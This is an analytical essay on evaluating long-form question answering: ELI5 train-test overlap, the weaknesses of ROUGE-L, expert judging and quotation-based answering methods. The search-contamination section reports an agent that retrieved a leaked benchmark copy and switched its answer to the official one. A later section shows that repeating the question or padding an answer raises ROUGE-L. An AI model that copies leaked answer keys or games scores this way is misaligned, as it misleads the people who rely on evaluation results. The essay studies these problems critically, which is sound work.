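None of this proves that the neural system copied. Its answers clearly imitate Reddit. The answer on why boats are white, for example, ends with an "Edit" in which the writer "forgot to mention that the other answers about visibility" are also true, although there are no other answers. But a model can learn this style from thousands of posts without reproducing any one of them. Searching the training answers for long runs of words that also occur in the generated ones would test for copying directly, but the researchers report no such search.

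They compared the system's results on validation questions with and without a paraphrase in the training set. If the system relied on stored answers, it should do better on the questions with a paraphrase.

| | ROUGE-L | Right page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase found by the classifier | 24.6 | 17.0% |
| No paraphrase found by the classifier | 24.2 | 10.4% |
| Paraphrase found by human raters | 24.3 | 14.0% |
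| No paraphrase found by human raters | 24.8 | 5.3% |

ROUGE-L is nearly the same for test questions with and without a paraphrase in the training set. When human ratings are used to separate the two groups, it is slightly higher for the questions without one. The simplest reading is that training on a paraphrase didn't help the system, which would be evidence against the idea that memorised answers made retrieval unnecessary.

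There are several reasons to doubt this reading. The classifier separates the questions poorly. On the 300 questions that people also rated, it found paraphrases for 46% and the raters found them for 81%, so even if all its positives were right, about two thirds of the questions it passed as new had a paraphrase. The human ratings are better, but they leave only 53 questions without a paraphrase, too few to detect a difference of about a point. Even those 53 have training questions on similar topics, so the generator could still have answered largely from storage by drawing on several related answers.

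It is also possible that the answers to the overlapping questions were better but ROUGE-L didn't detect the difference. Results on short answers, which are much easier to mark as right or wrong, make this more plausible. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked by hand 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets and found a paraphrase in the training set for 28% to 34% of them. Most of the paraphrases differ by only a word or two, like "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

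On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, BART without retrieval got 67.6% of the overlapping questions right. It got 10.2% of new questions right when their answers appeared somewhere in the training set, and 0.8% when they didn't. Its overall score of 26.5% was no better than that of a program that returns the answer to the most similar training question (26.7%). The RAG system, which uses retrieval, did only slightly better than BART on overlapping questions (70.7%) but much better where the answer was new (24.8%). BART also outscored the retrieval systems on ELI5, and it may well have relied on memory there too, although nobody has tested this.

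Memorising does not explain all of such a gap. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 on only 256 questions from TriviaQA, another of the three datasets, because they were worried about overlap. Without web access, it correctly answered 75.9% of the questions that have a paraphrase in TriviaQA's full training set and 52.9% of those that don't. UnitedQA, a system trained on far more of that set, scored 89.3% and 62.7%. The gap was therefore 23 points for GPT-3, despite its training on so few of the questions, and 27 for UnitedQA. GPT-3's earlier training data may have included some of the trivia websites, but a more mundane explanation is that repeated questions tend to be about well-known things and are easier.

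If that also holds for ELI5, the overlapping questions were easier and had stored answers, yet the ROUGE-L scores are flat. This suggests the problem lies at least partly with ROUGE-L, but it doesn't show how much the system had memorised.

The difference in retrieval is much clearer. In the classifier's split of all 1,507 validation questions, the retriever ranked the right page first for 17.0% of the overlapping questions and 10.4% of the others, too large a gap to be chance. The retriever was trained on the training answers, so it would naturally encode a question better if it had seen a paraphrase of it. Wikipedia may also cover popular topics better. A third possibility is an artefact of the method, because the same encoder searched for both the paraphrases and the Wikipedia pages. If it encoded a question badly, it would probably have missed both, and the question would have been counted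 as non-overlapping with a poor retrieval score. Whatever the reason, the system had better pages for the overlapping questions but its answers scored no higher, as one would expect if it made little use of the pages.

### Removing the overlap

Krishna and colleagues suggest two ways of building a cleaner dataset. One is to search for paraphrases automatically, have people confirm them, and then remove the confirmed ones. They paid each rater four cents per pair, so having three raters judge seven pairs would cost 84 cents per question. Checking the 1,507 validation questions would cost about $1,300, and checking the original dataset's 35,000 held-out questions would cost about $29,000, not including the cost of verifying the ratings.

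A bigger problem is that few questions would remain. Removing 81% of the validation set would leave fewer than 300, and if the test set overlaps to the same degree, its 600 questions would shrink to a little over 100. The researchers therefore recommend pooling all the questions and splitting them again. This works only if all the paraphrases of a question go to the same side of the split. Mahapatra and colleagues were trying out a clustering method that could group them, but had not finished it. Scores on the new split would also not be comparable with earlier ones. And because the KILT annotators labelled Wikipedia pages only for the present validation and test questions, someone would have to label pages for any other questions moved into those sets.

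The other suggestion is to hold out entire topics, for example by excluding all sports questions from the training set. This needs no pairwise checking, and it also removes training questions that are merely similar to test questions, which every item in the human sample had. But it changes what the score measures, because a system that has never seen a sports question faces a harder task than one in ordinary use. A low score might reflect unfamiliar vocabulary as much as an inability to use evidence.

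Neither remedy helps much with general-purpose language models, because their training data may include the original Reddit threads however researchers split the dataset. A model that can search the web could also find the threads without having memorised them.

### When the answers are on the web

Searching the web for an ELI5 question may well bring up the Reddit thread it came from, with the reference answer at the top. Fan and colleagues excluded Reddit from the web pages they collected for the dataset. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the live web through Bing, and Nakano and colleagues removed all results and links to Reddit and Quora "to prevent the model copying answers from those sites". They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the reference answer if they had supplied one.

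The ten-word rule catches websites that republish a thread word for word, but not reworded copies. Many questions are too short to trigger it. For example, "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" has nine words, so a page could repeat it in full and pass, unless it also repeated part of the reference answer. The filters also can't remove anything GPT-3 learned from Reddit before it began to browse.

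Even so, copying the reference answers probably doesn't explain WebGPT's main result on ELI5. People compared its answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. A perfect copy of the Reddit answer could only have tied. An automatic score based on word overlap could not have ruled out copying, because it would have given a perfect copy the highest possible score.

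Recent search agents often run without such filters. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term search-time contamination for cases in which an agent's search finds clues to the answer that come from the test set itself. The paper tested three of Perplexity's agents on benchmarks with short answers, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of these questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent reached a wrong answer, compared it with the official one and switched to the official answer.

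To check whether the copies made a difference, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than comparing affected with unaffected questions, which might differ in difficulty. The effect on the overall score is small, about half a point if the 15% means percentage points. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers counted only copies with "huggingface" and the benchmark's name in the web address. Limiting the search to pages from before a benchmark's release also lowered scores, so other websites may have leaked answers too, although the drop could also come from losing legitimate information on newer pages.

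In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the contents of the pages as well as their addresses. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and had a language model judge whether a page revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, a large collection of medical exam questions, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups are equally difficult, the leaks raised its score by two or three percentage points.

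The abstract reports inflation of up to 4%, based on the medical and biological questions in Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which its search results contained no sign of a benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found the answer itself for only three of the 149, so detected copying can account for at most two percentage points. The other 72 questions may have been easier.

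A system can also find leaked answers that it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers probably made little difference to its score, although anyone reading its list of sources would have good reason to be suspicious.

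For long answers, it is harder to say what counts as a leak. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate on PubMedQA was 78%. A good researcher would look for the article that answers a medical question, but PubMedQA's questions were made from articles in PubMed, so that article is also the source of the test question. ASQA and CLAPNQ raise the same difficulty, since their answers draw on Wikipedia, which any search system would reasonably consult. A Reddit thread is less reliable, but a real user might be happy to get its best answer.

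Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents, publishing their full search logs and restricting access to the test questions. With a closed collection, evaluators can remove the source of the reference answer and keep other evidence, but the search is less realistic. Access restrictions are difficult to enforce. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam had already restricted access to it, but Han and colleagues found copies that other people had re-uploaded. Some of those people had removed the canary string, a marker that developers use to keep test data out of training.

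## What word-overlap scores reward

An answer copied from a similar training question may be a good answer to the new one, but ROUGE-L also gives respectable scores to text that answers nothing, such as the question repeated several times. On ELI5, repeating the question scored about as well as real retrieval systems, and the leading system outscored human answers that people clearly preferred to its own.

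### How a repeated question scores

Substituting precision and recall into the formula for ROUGE-L gives a simpler form. If the answer has $m$ words, the reference $n$ words and their longest shared sequence $\ell$ words, then

$$F=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}.$$

In an invented example, a 10-word question and a 120-word reference answer share a sequence of 6 words. Submitting the question as the answer scores $12/130\approx 0.09$. Writing the question five times makes a 50-word answer, and because gaps are allowed, each copy can match words further along in the reference than the copy before it. If the shared sequence grows to 20 words, the score rises to $40/170\approx 0.24$, although the text still doesn't answer the question.

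Precision falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in this example because a smaller share of the text now matches. But recall rises from 0.05 to 0.17, and $F$ always lies closer to the smaller of the two, so the gain in recall outweighs the loss in precision.

More generally, suppose someone adds $b$ words to an answer and the shared sequence grows by $a$ words. The score rises whenever

$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{\ell}{m+n}=\frac{F}{2}.$$

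At a ROUGE-L score of 0.24, adding text raises the score if more than about one in eight of the added words extends the sequence shared with the reference answer. Words like "the", "of" and "is" make up a large part of any English text, and ROUGE-L gives each of them the same weight as "Faraday", so even irrelevant sentences can often raise the score.

### The bounds on ELI5

Krishna and colleagues measured the gap in ROUGE-L scores between worthless text and good answers. For the worthless text, they scored the question repeated five times and a random answer from the training set. For the good answers, they used the human answers, which average 12 per ELI5 question. They scored the longest one against the others and also recorded the highest score between any two human answers to the same question. The table gives the results on the validation set, along with unigram F1, KILT's other answer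 score, which counts shared words regardless of order.

| | ROUGE-L | Unigram F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| BART with DPR | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Leading system | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | 26.7 |
| Best human answer | 26.2 | 29.5 |

The copied question scores higher on ROUGE-L than both RAG and BART with DPR. On the test set it scored 16.9, still ahead of RAG but just behind BART with DPR. The best human answer scores only about six points higher than the copied question. The leading system scores between the two, three points above the longest human answer.

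The human scores are probably somewhat too low. The longest human answer was scored against one fewer reference than the system's answers were, and unusually long answers lose precision. Redditors can also read earlier replies before writing their own, so they may have avoided repeating them. The longest human answer scores higher than the system on unigram F1, and the copied question scores lower than both retrieval systems, so part of the problem is specific to ROUGE-L. But a random training answer still scores higher than RAG on unigram F1.

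To see whether the system's answers really were better than the human ones, Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers a question with the system's answer and the longest human answer, in random order. The volunteers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%. On factual correctness, the human answers received 65 votes and the system's received 2, with 19 ties. The volunteers said afterwards that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually drifted off topic. Drifting lowers a ROUGE-L score only slightly as long as the answer keeps using common words.

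The volunteers may have been partly swayed by length, since the human answer they saw was the longest available. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, reanalysed these votes together with those for the system's less cautious setting, leaving out ties. In 419 comparisons, always choosing the longer answer matched the volunteers' choice 61% of the time, while always choosing the human answer matched it 81% of the time. Length therefore explains only part of the preference. Choosing the answer with the higher ROUGE score matched their choice 43% of the time, less often than choosing at random would.

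### Length, style and the range of good answers

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting their system's answers short. The full answers, about 187 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, scored 24.4. The first half scored 23.4, and the first tenth, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4, which is higher than RAG's full answers scored on the same questions. A likely reason is that ROUGE-L takes the best match among a dozen references of different lengths, so even a fragment can score well if it closely matches a short reference.

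They then repeated each fragment until it was as long as the original answer. Repeating the first tenth ten times raised its score only from 17.4 to 18.2, so length helps mainly when it adds new words that occur in the references. Repeating the question works better, probably because the references are likely to contain its words.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much answer length raised the leading system's score. A publicly available BART-based system for ELI5 wrote about 59 words per answer. When its answers were cut to a similar length, the leading system still scored 22.2, compared with 18.5 for BART with DPR. If the BART systems in the ranking wrote equally short answers, length would account for about two of the six points between the leading system and BART with DPR.

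Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect with newer language models. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, they collected 5,236 answers from seven models and found that ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer. The two results are compatible because extra words raise the score only while enough of them match the reference, and a model that writes far more than the reference soon has no words left to match. ROUGE-L thus gives higher scores to answers about as long as the references, regardless of the length a reader would want.

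Matching the style of the expected answers also raises the score. For the question about shielding electronics, Krishna and colleagues drew a random training answer, which explained why "fast lane/slow lane" is a misleading expression. It scored 19.4, compared with 19.0 for the system's answer from retrieved passages and 18.6 for the human answer. The random answer is off topic, but it is a Reddit explanation of the right length, and such explanations share a lot of ordinary phrasing.

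A good answer may share few words with the references. "What causes traffic?" has many reasonable answers, and people explain it with different analogies. Xian and colleagues found that how well ROUGE-L tracks human ratings depends on the kind of question. They had people rate 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness, then computed the rank correlation between those ratings and ROUGE-L, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On WikiEval, whose factual questions come from Wikipedia pages, the correlation was 55.8. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, it was −7.9 overall and between −14.4 and 29.2 for individual models, so ROUGE-L was practically useless there.

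The correlation was also low on ASQA, at 11.4, even though ASQA's human answers resemble each other much more than ELI5's do. Whether an ASQA answer is right depends on a few names and dates, but a wrong year is only one mismatched word under ROUGE-L. Checking only whether the expected names and dates occur in the answer, which is also a form of word matching, gave a correlation of 41.4.

### Whether human judges settle the matter

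People could judge the answers instead of ROUGE-L, and the volunteers did notice what it had missed. But the human answers were very different from the system's, and the volunteers had much more trouble choosing between two answers by the same system. Most volunteers' field was computer science, while the questions covered history, politics and biology. They spent about two minutes on each pair and found it especially hard to judge an answer that was partly right and then repeated or contradicted itself. Their choices also only ranked the two answers, which could both be very good or very poor.

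Xu and colleagues instead hired 13 experts with degrees in seven fields. The experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, and their 260 judgements cost $845. To reduce the chance that GPT-3 had been trained on the answers, the researchers used Reddit questions posted after its training data ended. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers, written without retrieval, to highly upvoted human answers 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in law and economics and 24% in history, though the law result comes from one expert and ten questions. When the model's answer is better, raising its similarity score by moving it closer to the human answer may make it worse.

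The experts also gave different reasons from non-experts. In 50 written justifications from each group, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers who had judged WebGPT's answers mentioned it 20 times. Experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for crowd workers, who paid more attention to conciseness and specific detail. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any given factor. It is still plausible that people who can't check an answer's facts judge it by the qualities they can see.

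However, two experts in the same field chose the same answer only about 80% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues consider this disagreement reasonable, since one reader may value completeness more and another brevity. They therefore recommend asking about accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding separately instead of asking which answer is better overall.

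Longer answers are more expensive to evaluate. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank research reports by different systems, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and cost roughly $25 at the experts' average wage of $31 an hour. The experts agreed with each other 55% of the time, with ties allowed. Hwang and colleagues conclude that these preferences can be used to rank whole systems, where individual disagreements partly average out, but not to decide whether a particular report is good or whether a score for one aspect of quality works. For those decisions, they recommend having experts judge each aspect directly.

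### Scores trained on human judgements

Experts are slow and expensive, so one alternative is to train a model to predict their choices. Xu and colleagues trained two such models, Longformer (a small language model for long texts) and a version of GPT-3, on part of a set of 17,598 comparisons collected for WebGPT. They then tested how often these models and other scoring methods picked the answer the experts had preferred.

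| | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 58% |
| BERTScore (compares word meanings with the reference) | 57% |
| Longer answer | 68% |
| Trained Longformer | 67% |
| Trained GPT-3 | 69% |
| Another expert | 80% |

A set of 129 pairs is too small to distinguish the trained models from the rule of picking the longer answer. The models may have learned little more than that rule, although it was much less accurate on other data. For example, when people chose between human answers and WebGPT's, the rule matched their choice 52% of the time and the trained Longformer matched it 62%.

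*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and harder test, with 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. Its references come from exams and Reddit, and experts checked that they covered the key points. Annotators spent about seven minutes on each comparison, looking for these points in both answers, and could declare a tie. ROUGE-1, a variant that counts shared single words, was correct on 55.5% of the English comparisons. GPT-4o was correct on 61.7%, and Auto-J, a model trained to evaluate answers, had the best automatic score at 66.8%. Three annotators with doctorates averaged at least 73%.

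The claim that no automatic score comes close to human judgement can make the gap between the scores and the annotators seem larger than it is. Fan, Ling and colleagues deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which makes every method look worse than it would on ordinary answers. Ties also account for some of the errors. ROUGE returns a tie only when two scores match to three decimal places, and even the best language model recognised just 9.2% of the English ties. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

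*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate grading scheme for each question. Scores from these schemes matched human preferences in 65.7% of pairs of reports. Two experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of the same kind of comparison, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit for any score trained on their choices. That limit is probably too low, because predicting what most experts would choose can be easier than predicting one expert's choice. But no score can be right about which answer is better when experts are evenly divided.

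### Where word overlap is still in use

ROUGE remains common because it takes little compute, needs no language model and always gives the same score for the same texts. Researchers use it, for example, when testing detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They need to know which answers are wrong to test a detector, and many mark an answer as wrong whenever its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3.

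Labelling answers by ROUGE-L works badly when the reference is only a name. If the reference is "Carl Weathers", the correct answer "The actor who played Apollo Creed in the movie Rocky is Carl Weathers" shares only 2 of its 13 words with the reference, so it scores $4/15\approx 0.27$ and counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with human judgements of 200 short answers and found that only 40% of the answers labelled wrong were wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers for which ROUGE-L and a language model gave different labels, so the error rate is probably lower in normal use.

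Such errors can make a detector look better than it is, because one that merely flags long answers will agree with the faulty labels. One detector flags answers to which the model that wrote them assigned a low probability. It rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 85% of the time when ROUGE-L supplied the labels, but only 58% when a language model did. Guessing would give 50%.

Evaluations of long answers now usually report ROUGE-L alongside other scores. LongEval-RAG, a shared task at the CLEF 2026 conference, gives each system ten candidate documents per question and evaluates the answers by 33 measures, including ROUGE-L. In *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, Yang and Wu (2026) report results for nine versions of their system on 47 questions. The versions scored between 14.7 and 16.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and the organisers' naive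 baseline scored 8.2. ROUGE-L can evidently help identify a very poor system, since the baseline also did much worse on the other measures. For example, only 20% of the documents it cited were relevant to the question, compared with at least 92% for the nine versions.

ROUGE-L is much less useful for choosing between the nine versions. Two versions with effectively the same settings differed by 0.8 points, presumably because the language model worded its answers differently. That is a large part of the two-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The version with the highest ROUGE-L covered 29% of the expected facts, while another, one point lower, covered 37%. Three of the four versions with the best coverage had the three lowest ROUGE-L scores. With 47 questions, these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to choose a version by its ROUGE-L.

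Comparing ROUGE-L with other scores therefore helps show what has changed. If ROUGE-L rises while the coverage of expected facts stays the same, the new version has probably changed the wording or length of its answers, not their content. If both fall sharply, the problem is probably more serious. The other measures also need checking. TFC1, which Yang and Wu report, gives higher scores to answers that use the question's words more often, so an answer that copies the question might score very well.

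The copied question and the random answer are also useful baselines for any new dataset. On ELI5, they show that a system can get a ROUGE-L of 20 without answering anything. Yang and Wu don't give a score for a copied question, so it is hard to tell how much of their 15 to 17 points a system could get by copying the question.

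## Answers assembled from quoted passages

Unlike a repeated question, sentences copied from accurate passages usually give the reader accurate information. But they can all be on topic and still not answer the question.

Quote-stitching means building an answer mostly from spans copied from the retrieved passages. The name is descriptive, since researchers have no standard term for the practice. Its simplest measure is the copy share, the fraction of an answer's words that lie inside verbatim matches with the passages.

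### A supported answer that leaves the question open

Suppose someone asks "Should bread be kept in the fridge?" In this invented example, the search finds two accurate sentences in different articles, and the system joins them with one word of its own:

> Low temperatures slow the growth of mould on bread. However, bread goes stale faster in the fridge than at room temperature.

All of the answer's 21 words except "however" come from the passages, so its copy share is 20/21, or about 95%. The passages support both sentences, so the answer gets a perfect faithfulness score, but a reader still can't tell from it where to put the bread.

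A more useful answer would be "Keep it out of the fridge if you'll eat it before it goes mouldy." This follows from the two sentences, assuming the reader dislikes stale bread, but neither passage contains it. The system would have to write the advice itself and could get it wrong.

Copy share alone doesn't distinguish long quotations from scattered words. Long, Wu and colleagues address this in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) by measuring copying in two ways. Their algorithm starts at the first word of the answer, finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the passages, records it as a fragment and continues after it. If the answer has $|A|$ words and the fragments have lengths $|f|$, then

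$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|^2.$$

Coverage is the copy share. Density gives more weight to long fragments. The bread answer has fragments of 9 and 11 words, so its density is $(81+121)/21\approx 9.6$. If the same 20 words had matched the passages only one at a time, coverage and density would both be 0.95.

Because a single word counts as a fragment, coverage can be high without any real quotation. A one-word answer taken from the passages has a coverage of 1.0, even though it isn't stitched together from quotations. When Long and colleagues simply told the model Llama-3-8B to base its answers on the passages, the median coverage was 0.55 and the median density 2.7. Another method had a coverage of 1.0, but its median answer was four tokens long. Coverage is therefore informative only for longer answers, preferably together with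 density.

### From quotation to synthesis

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes five points on a scale from copying to free writing. The first is a list of excerpts, like a page of search results. The second is a quoted answer, which joins short quotations with as few other words as possible. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations but keeps all their information and adds none. An entailed answer may leave things out and draw conclusions, as long as the quotations imply everything in it. An abstractive answer may also contain claims without a source.

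If $Q$ stands for the quotations cited for a sentence $u$, a paraphrase requires $Q\Leftrightarrow u$, whereas entailment requires only $Q\Rightarrow u$. The difference shows in one test question, which asks whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from the same country. The quoted answer gives four quotations from which the reader can work out that one director was Argentine and the other is British. The paraphrased answer gives the same facts in new words, and only the entailed answer answers the question directly, beginning with "No".

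A system could likewise reword both bread sentences and reduce the copy share almost to zero, and the answer would still lack the conclusion the reader needs. A high copy share is therefore a reason to check whether an answer contains a conclusion, but a low copy share doesn't guarantee that it does.

### Quotes as evidence and quotes as the answer

Some systems write an answer and support it with quotations, while others build the answer from quotations. WebGPT is the first kind. It collected short excerpts from the pages it visited and used them as notes for writing an answer with citations. The model was free to draw conclusions from the excerpts.

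Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it, as they describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The reader sees the quotation next to the claim. Asked about Scooby-Doo, for example, the model answers "A Great Dane dog" and quotes an article that mentions the "talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". While the model writes the quotation, the software permits only text that occurs in the retrieved document, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it can choose a poor one.

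The model writes the claim before the quotation. If $c$ stands for the retrieved documents, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(\text{claim},\text{quote}\mid \text{question},c)=P(\text{claim}\mid \text{question},c)\cdot P(\text{quote}\mid \text{claim},\text{question},c).$$

The documents can influence the claim, but the model generates the claim first and then selects a quotation to fit it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that the quotation reflects why the model generated the claim. The quotation may therefore be post-rationalization, which Wallat and colleagues later described.

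Human raters judged whether each claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them the claim was true. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of a filtered set of Google questions and 67% of a filtered set of ELI5 questions. When it declined to answer the one-third of questions on which it was least confident, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

A quotation can support a false claim. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues report in *GopherCite* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of the system, that raters marked this reply as plausible and supported but not true. Under the rating instructions, it shouldn't have counted as supported either, because raters were supposed to reject any answer they knew to be false. The mistake is understandable, since the quotation matches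 the claim exactly and the problem is that the source is an advertisement. The researchers also note that some claims require several pieces of evidence and an argument connecting them, which a single quotation can't provide.

In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) describe what they call semi-extractive answering, in which the model copies names and facts from the passages, marks where each came from and writes only the words that connect them. They note that pasting all the passages together would maximize both information and copying, while an empty answer would be the most concise. Their compromise is to copy the core facts and otherwise aim for fluent text. They collected 4,009 such answers, written by people, to 1,376 questions.

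One of the questions is who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*. The human answer lists seven actors and the film, musical or series each appeared in. The question has no single answer, so a well-organised list answers it completely. The researchers chose questions with several answers for this reason, and they don't claim that the format suits every question.

Quote-Tuning trains a model to quote from memory. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) use a model that receives no passages to generate several answers to each question. They measure what share of the 25-character strings in each answer also occurs in Wikipedia. Then they pair answers of similar length and train the model to prefer the one with the higher share. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method based on pairs of better and worse answers.

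Training Llama-2-7B only on Google questions raised the share of matching strings from 34.9% to 54.5% on Google questions and from 26.8% to 41.4% on ELI5. ROUGE-L changed little, from 22.4 to 24.2 on Google questions and from 18.8 to 18.3 on ELI5. In one example, the original model's answer gives LeBron James the basketball record for Most Valuable Player awards but credits Bill Russell with more in the same sentence. The trained model gives the correct answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

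Zhang and colleagues argue that readers have less to verify when more of an answer matches Wikipedia. This is only partly convincing, because a 25-character match is only about five words long. It shows that the wording occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, perhaps in an article about someone else, and a model can join two genuine fragments into a false statement. The model also has no retrieved passages on which to base its answer.

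### The case for copying

Marked quotations are easy to check because the reader only has to confirm that they aren't out of context. If an answer paraphrases a source, the reader has to find the relevant part and compare the meaning. Schuster and colleagues timed people rating answers by the same model in two formats. Raters took less than half as long per word when the facts were marked quotations as when the answer was in the model's own words with citations. The quoted answers were longer, so raters saved a smaller share of the time per answer.

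The raters also found the quoted answers more correct and their sources more helpful, though slightly less fluent. Part of this advantage may come from better examples in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues tested this on the questions for which they could compute Disambig-F1, the ASQA score for how well specific questions can be answered from the long answer. The competing prompt scored 34.1. A prompt with their own examples, converted to ordinary citations, scored 39.0, and the original version with quotations scored 45.3. About five of the eleven points gained therefore came from the examples and six from the quotations.

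Misleading quotations seem to be rare. Worledge and colleagues found only three clear cases among 1,383 citations in quoted answers, all taken out of context. In one, the model quoted a statement that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The source was a multiple-choice exercise that listed this as an option without endorsing it.

Long and colleagues go further and treat copying as a way to make models rely on their passages. They tested six models on 839 questions and noticed that those that copied more made fewer claims that the passages didn't support. Six models are too few to show that copying was the reason, so the researchers trained models to copy and measured the effect.

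First, the researchers used prompts to produce three kinds of answer made up largely of copied text. One kind consists of relevant sentences put in order. Another adds linking sentences of up to 15 words. For the third, one model writes an answer and revises it to copy more, based on another model's reviews, for up to five rounds. The researchers added three ordinary answers to each question and filtered all six for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency. A language model then compared the remaining answers in pairs to find the best one.

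When the correct answer to a question was known, the researchers added it to the end of the best copied answer and added wrong answers to the other copied ones. They then used DPO to train a model, CopyPasteLLM, to prefer the best answer. Training required only 365 questions with passages, each of which yielded about five preference pairs.

The main test, FaithEval, pairs multiple-choice science questions with passages that contradict established facts, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. The table compares CopyPasteLLM with the best other method tested on each model.

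| | Correct option, best other method | Correct option, CopyPasteLLM | Expected answer in written response, best other method | Expected answer in written response, CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% | 36.2% | 41.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.2 to 24.5% is the difference, in percentage points, between the first two columns. In that test, the model outputs a single letter, so its answer contains no copied text. When it writes out its reasoning, the gain is 0.5 to 6.4 points. This second measure may be too strict, because it requires the exact wording of rather long expected answers. Even so, the large gains show only that training on copied answers made the models follow the passage. They don't show that long copied answers are better.

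The comparison also favours CopyPasteLLM in two ways. First, 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. The researchers removed these from the test, but CopyPasteLLM had still been trained on the same kind of question, and the other methods had not. Second, its largest gain is on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers didn't test Context-DPO, the strongest competitor on the other two models. ConFiQA, another set of questions with altered passages, is a fairer comparison because CopyPasteLLM wasn't trained on it. On Llama-3-8B, CopyPasteLLM beat the best of the other methods not trained on ConFiQA by 5 to 9 points, which is still a good result for so little training data.

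It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from copying. Accuracy fell when Long and colleagues left the copied answers out of the training data. It often fell close to the untrained model's accuracy when they kept the copied answers but left out the correct and wrong answers added at the end. The copied text seems to help, but the model apparently also has to learn to finish with a definite answer.

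The researchers also looked at the probabilities the model assigned to words at each step. They counted words from the passage as evidence that the model relied on it, and words from an answer written without the passage as evidence of reliance on memory. CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to words from the passage. But a model trained to copy would do this whether or not it had learned to treat the passage as reliable, so the finding adds little to the accuracy results.

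CopyPasteLLM assumes that the passages contain enough information to answer the question, which Long and colleagues list as a limitation. They tested something close to this assumption with PubMedQA, whose medical questions are labelled according to whether experts readily agreed on the answer. Training raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where experts readily agreed, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% where they had to negotiate. On the negotiated questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly. The researchers suggest that ambiguous evidence may contain no sentence that settles the question. They also warn that the model may reproduce errors in its sources. Training improved accuracy when the passages were correct, but a model that learns to accept false passages will also accept them outside a test.

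More copying does not always help. CoCoLex, a competing method, had a median coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 on Llama-3-8B, so it copied very long stretches of the passages. Only 17.9% of its written responses on FaithEval contained the expected answer, about half the share for an ordinary prompt.

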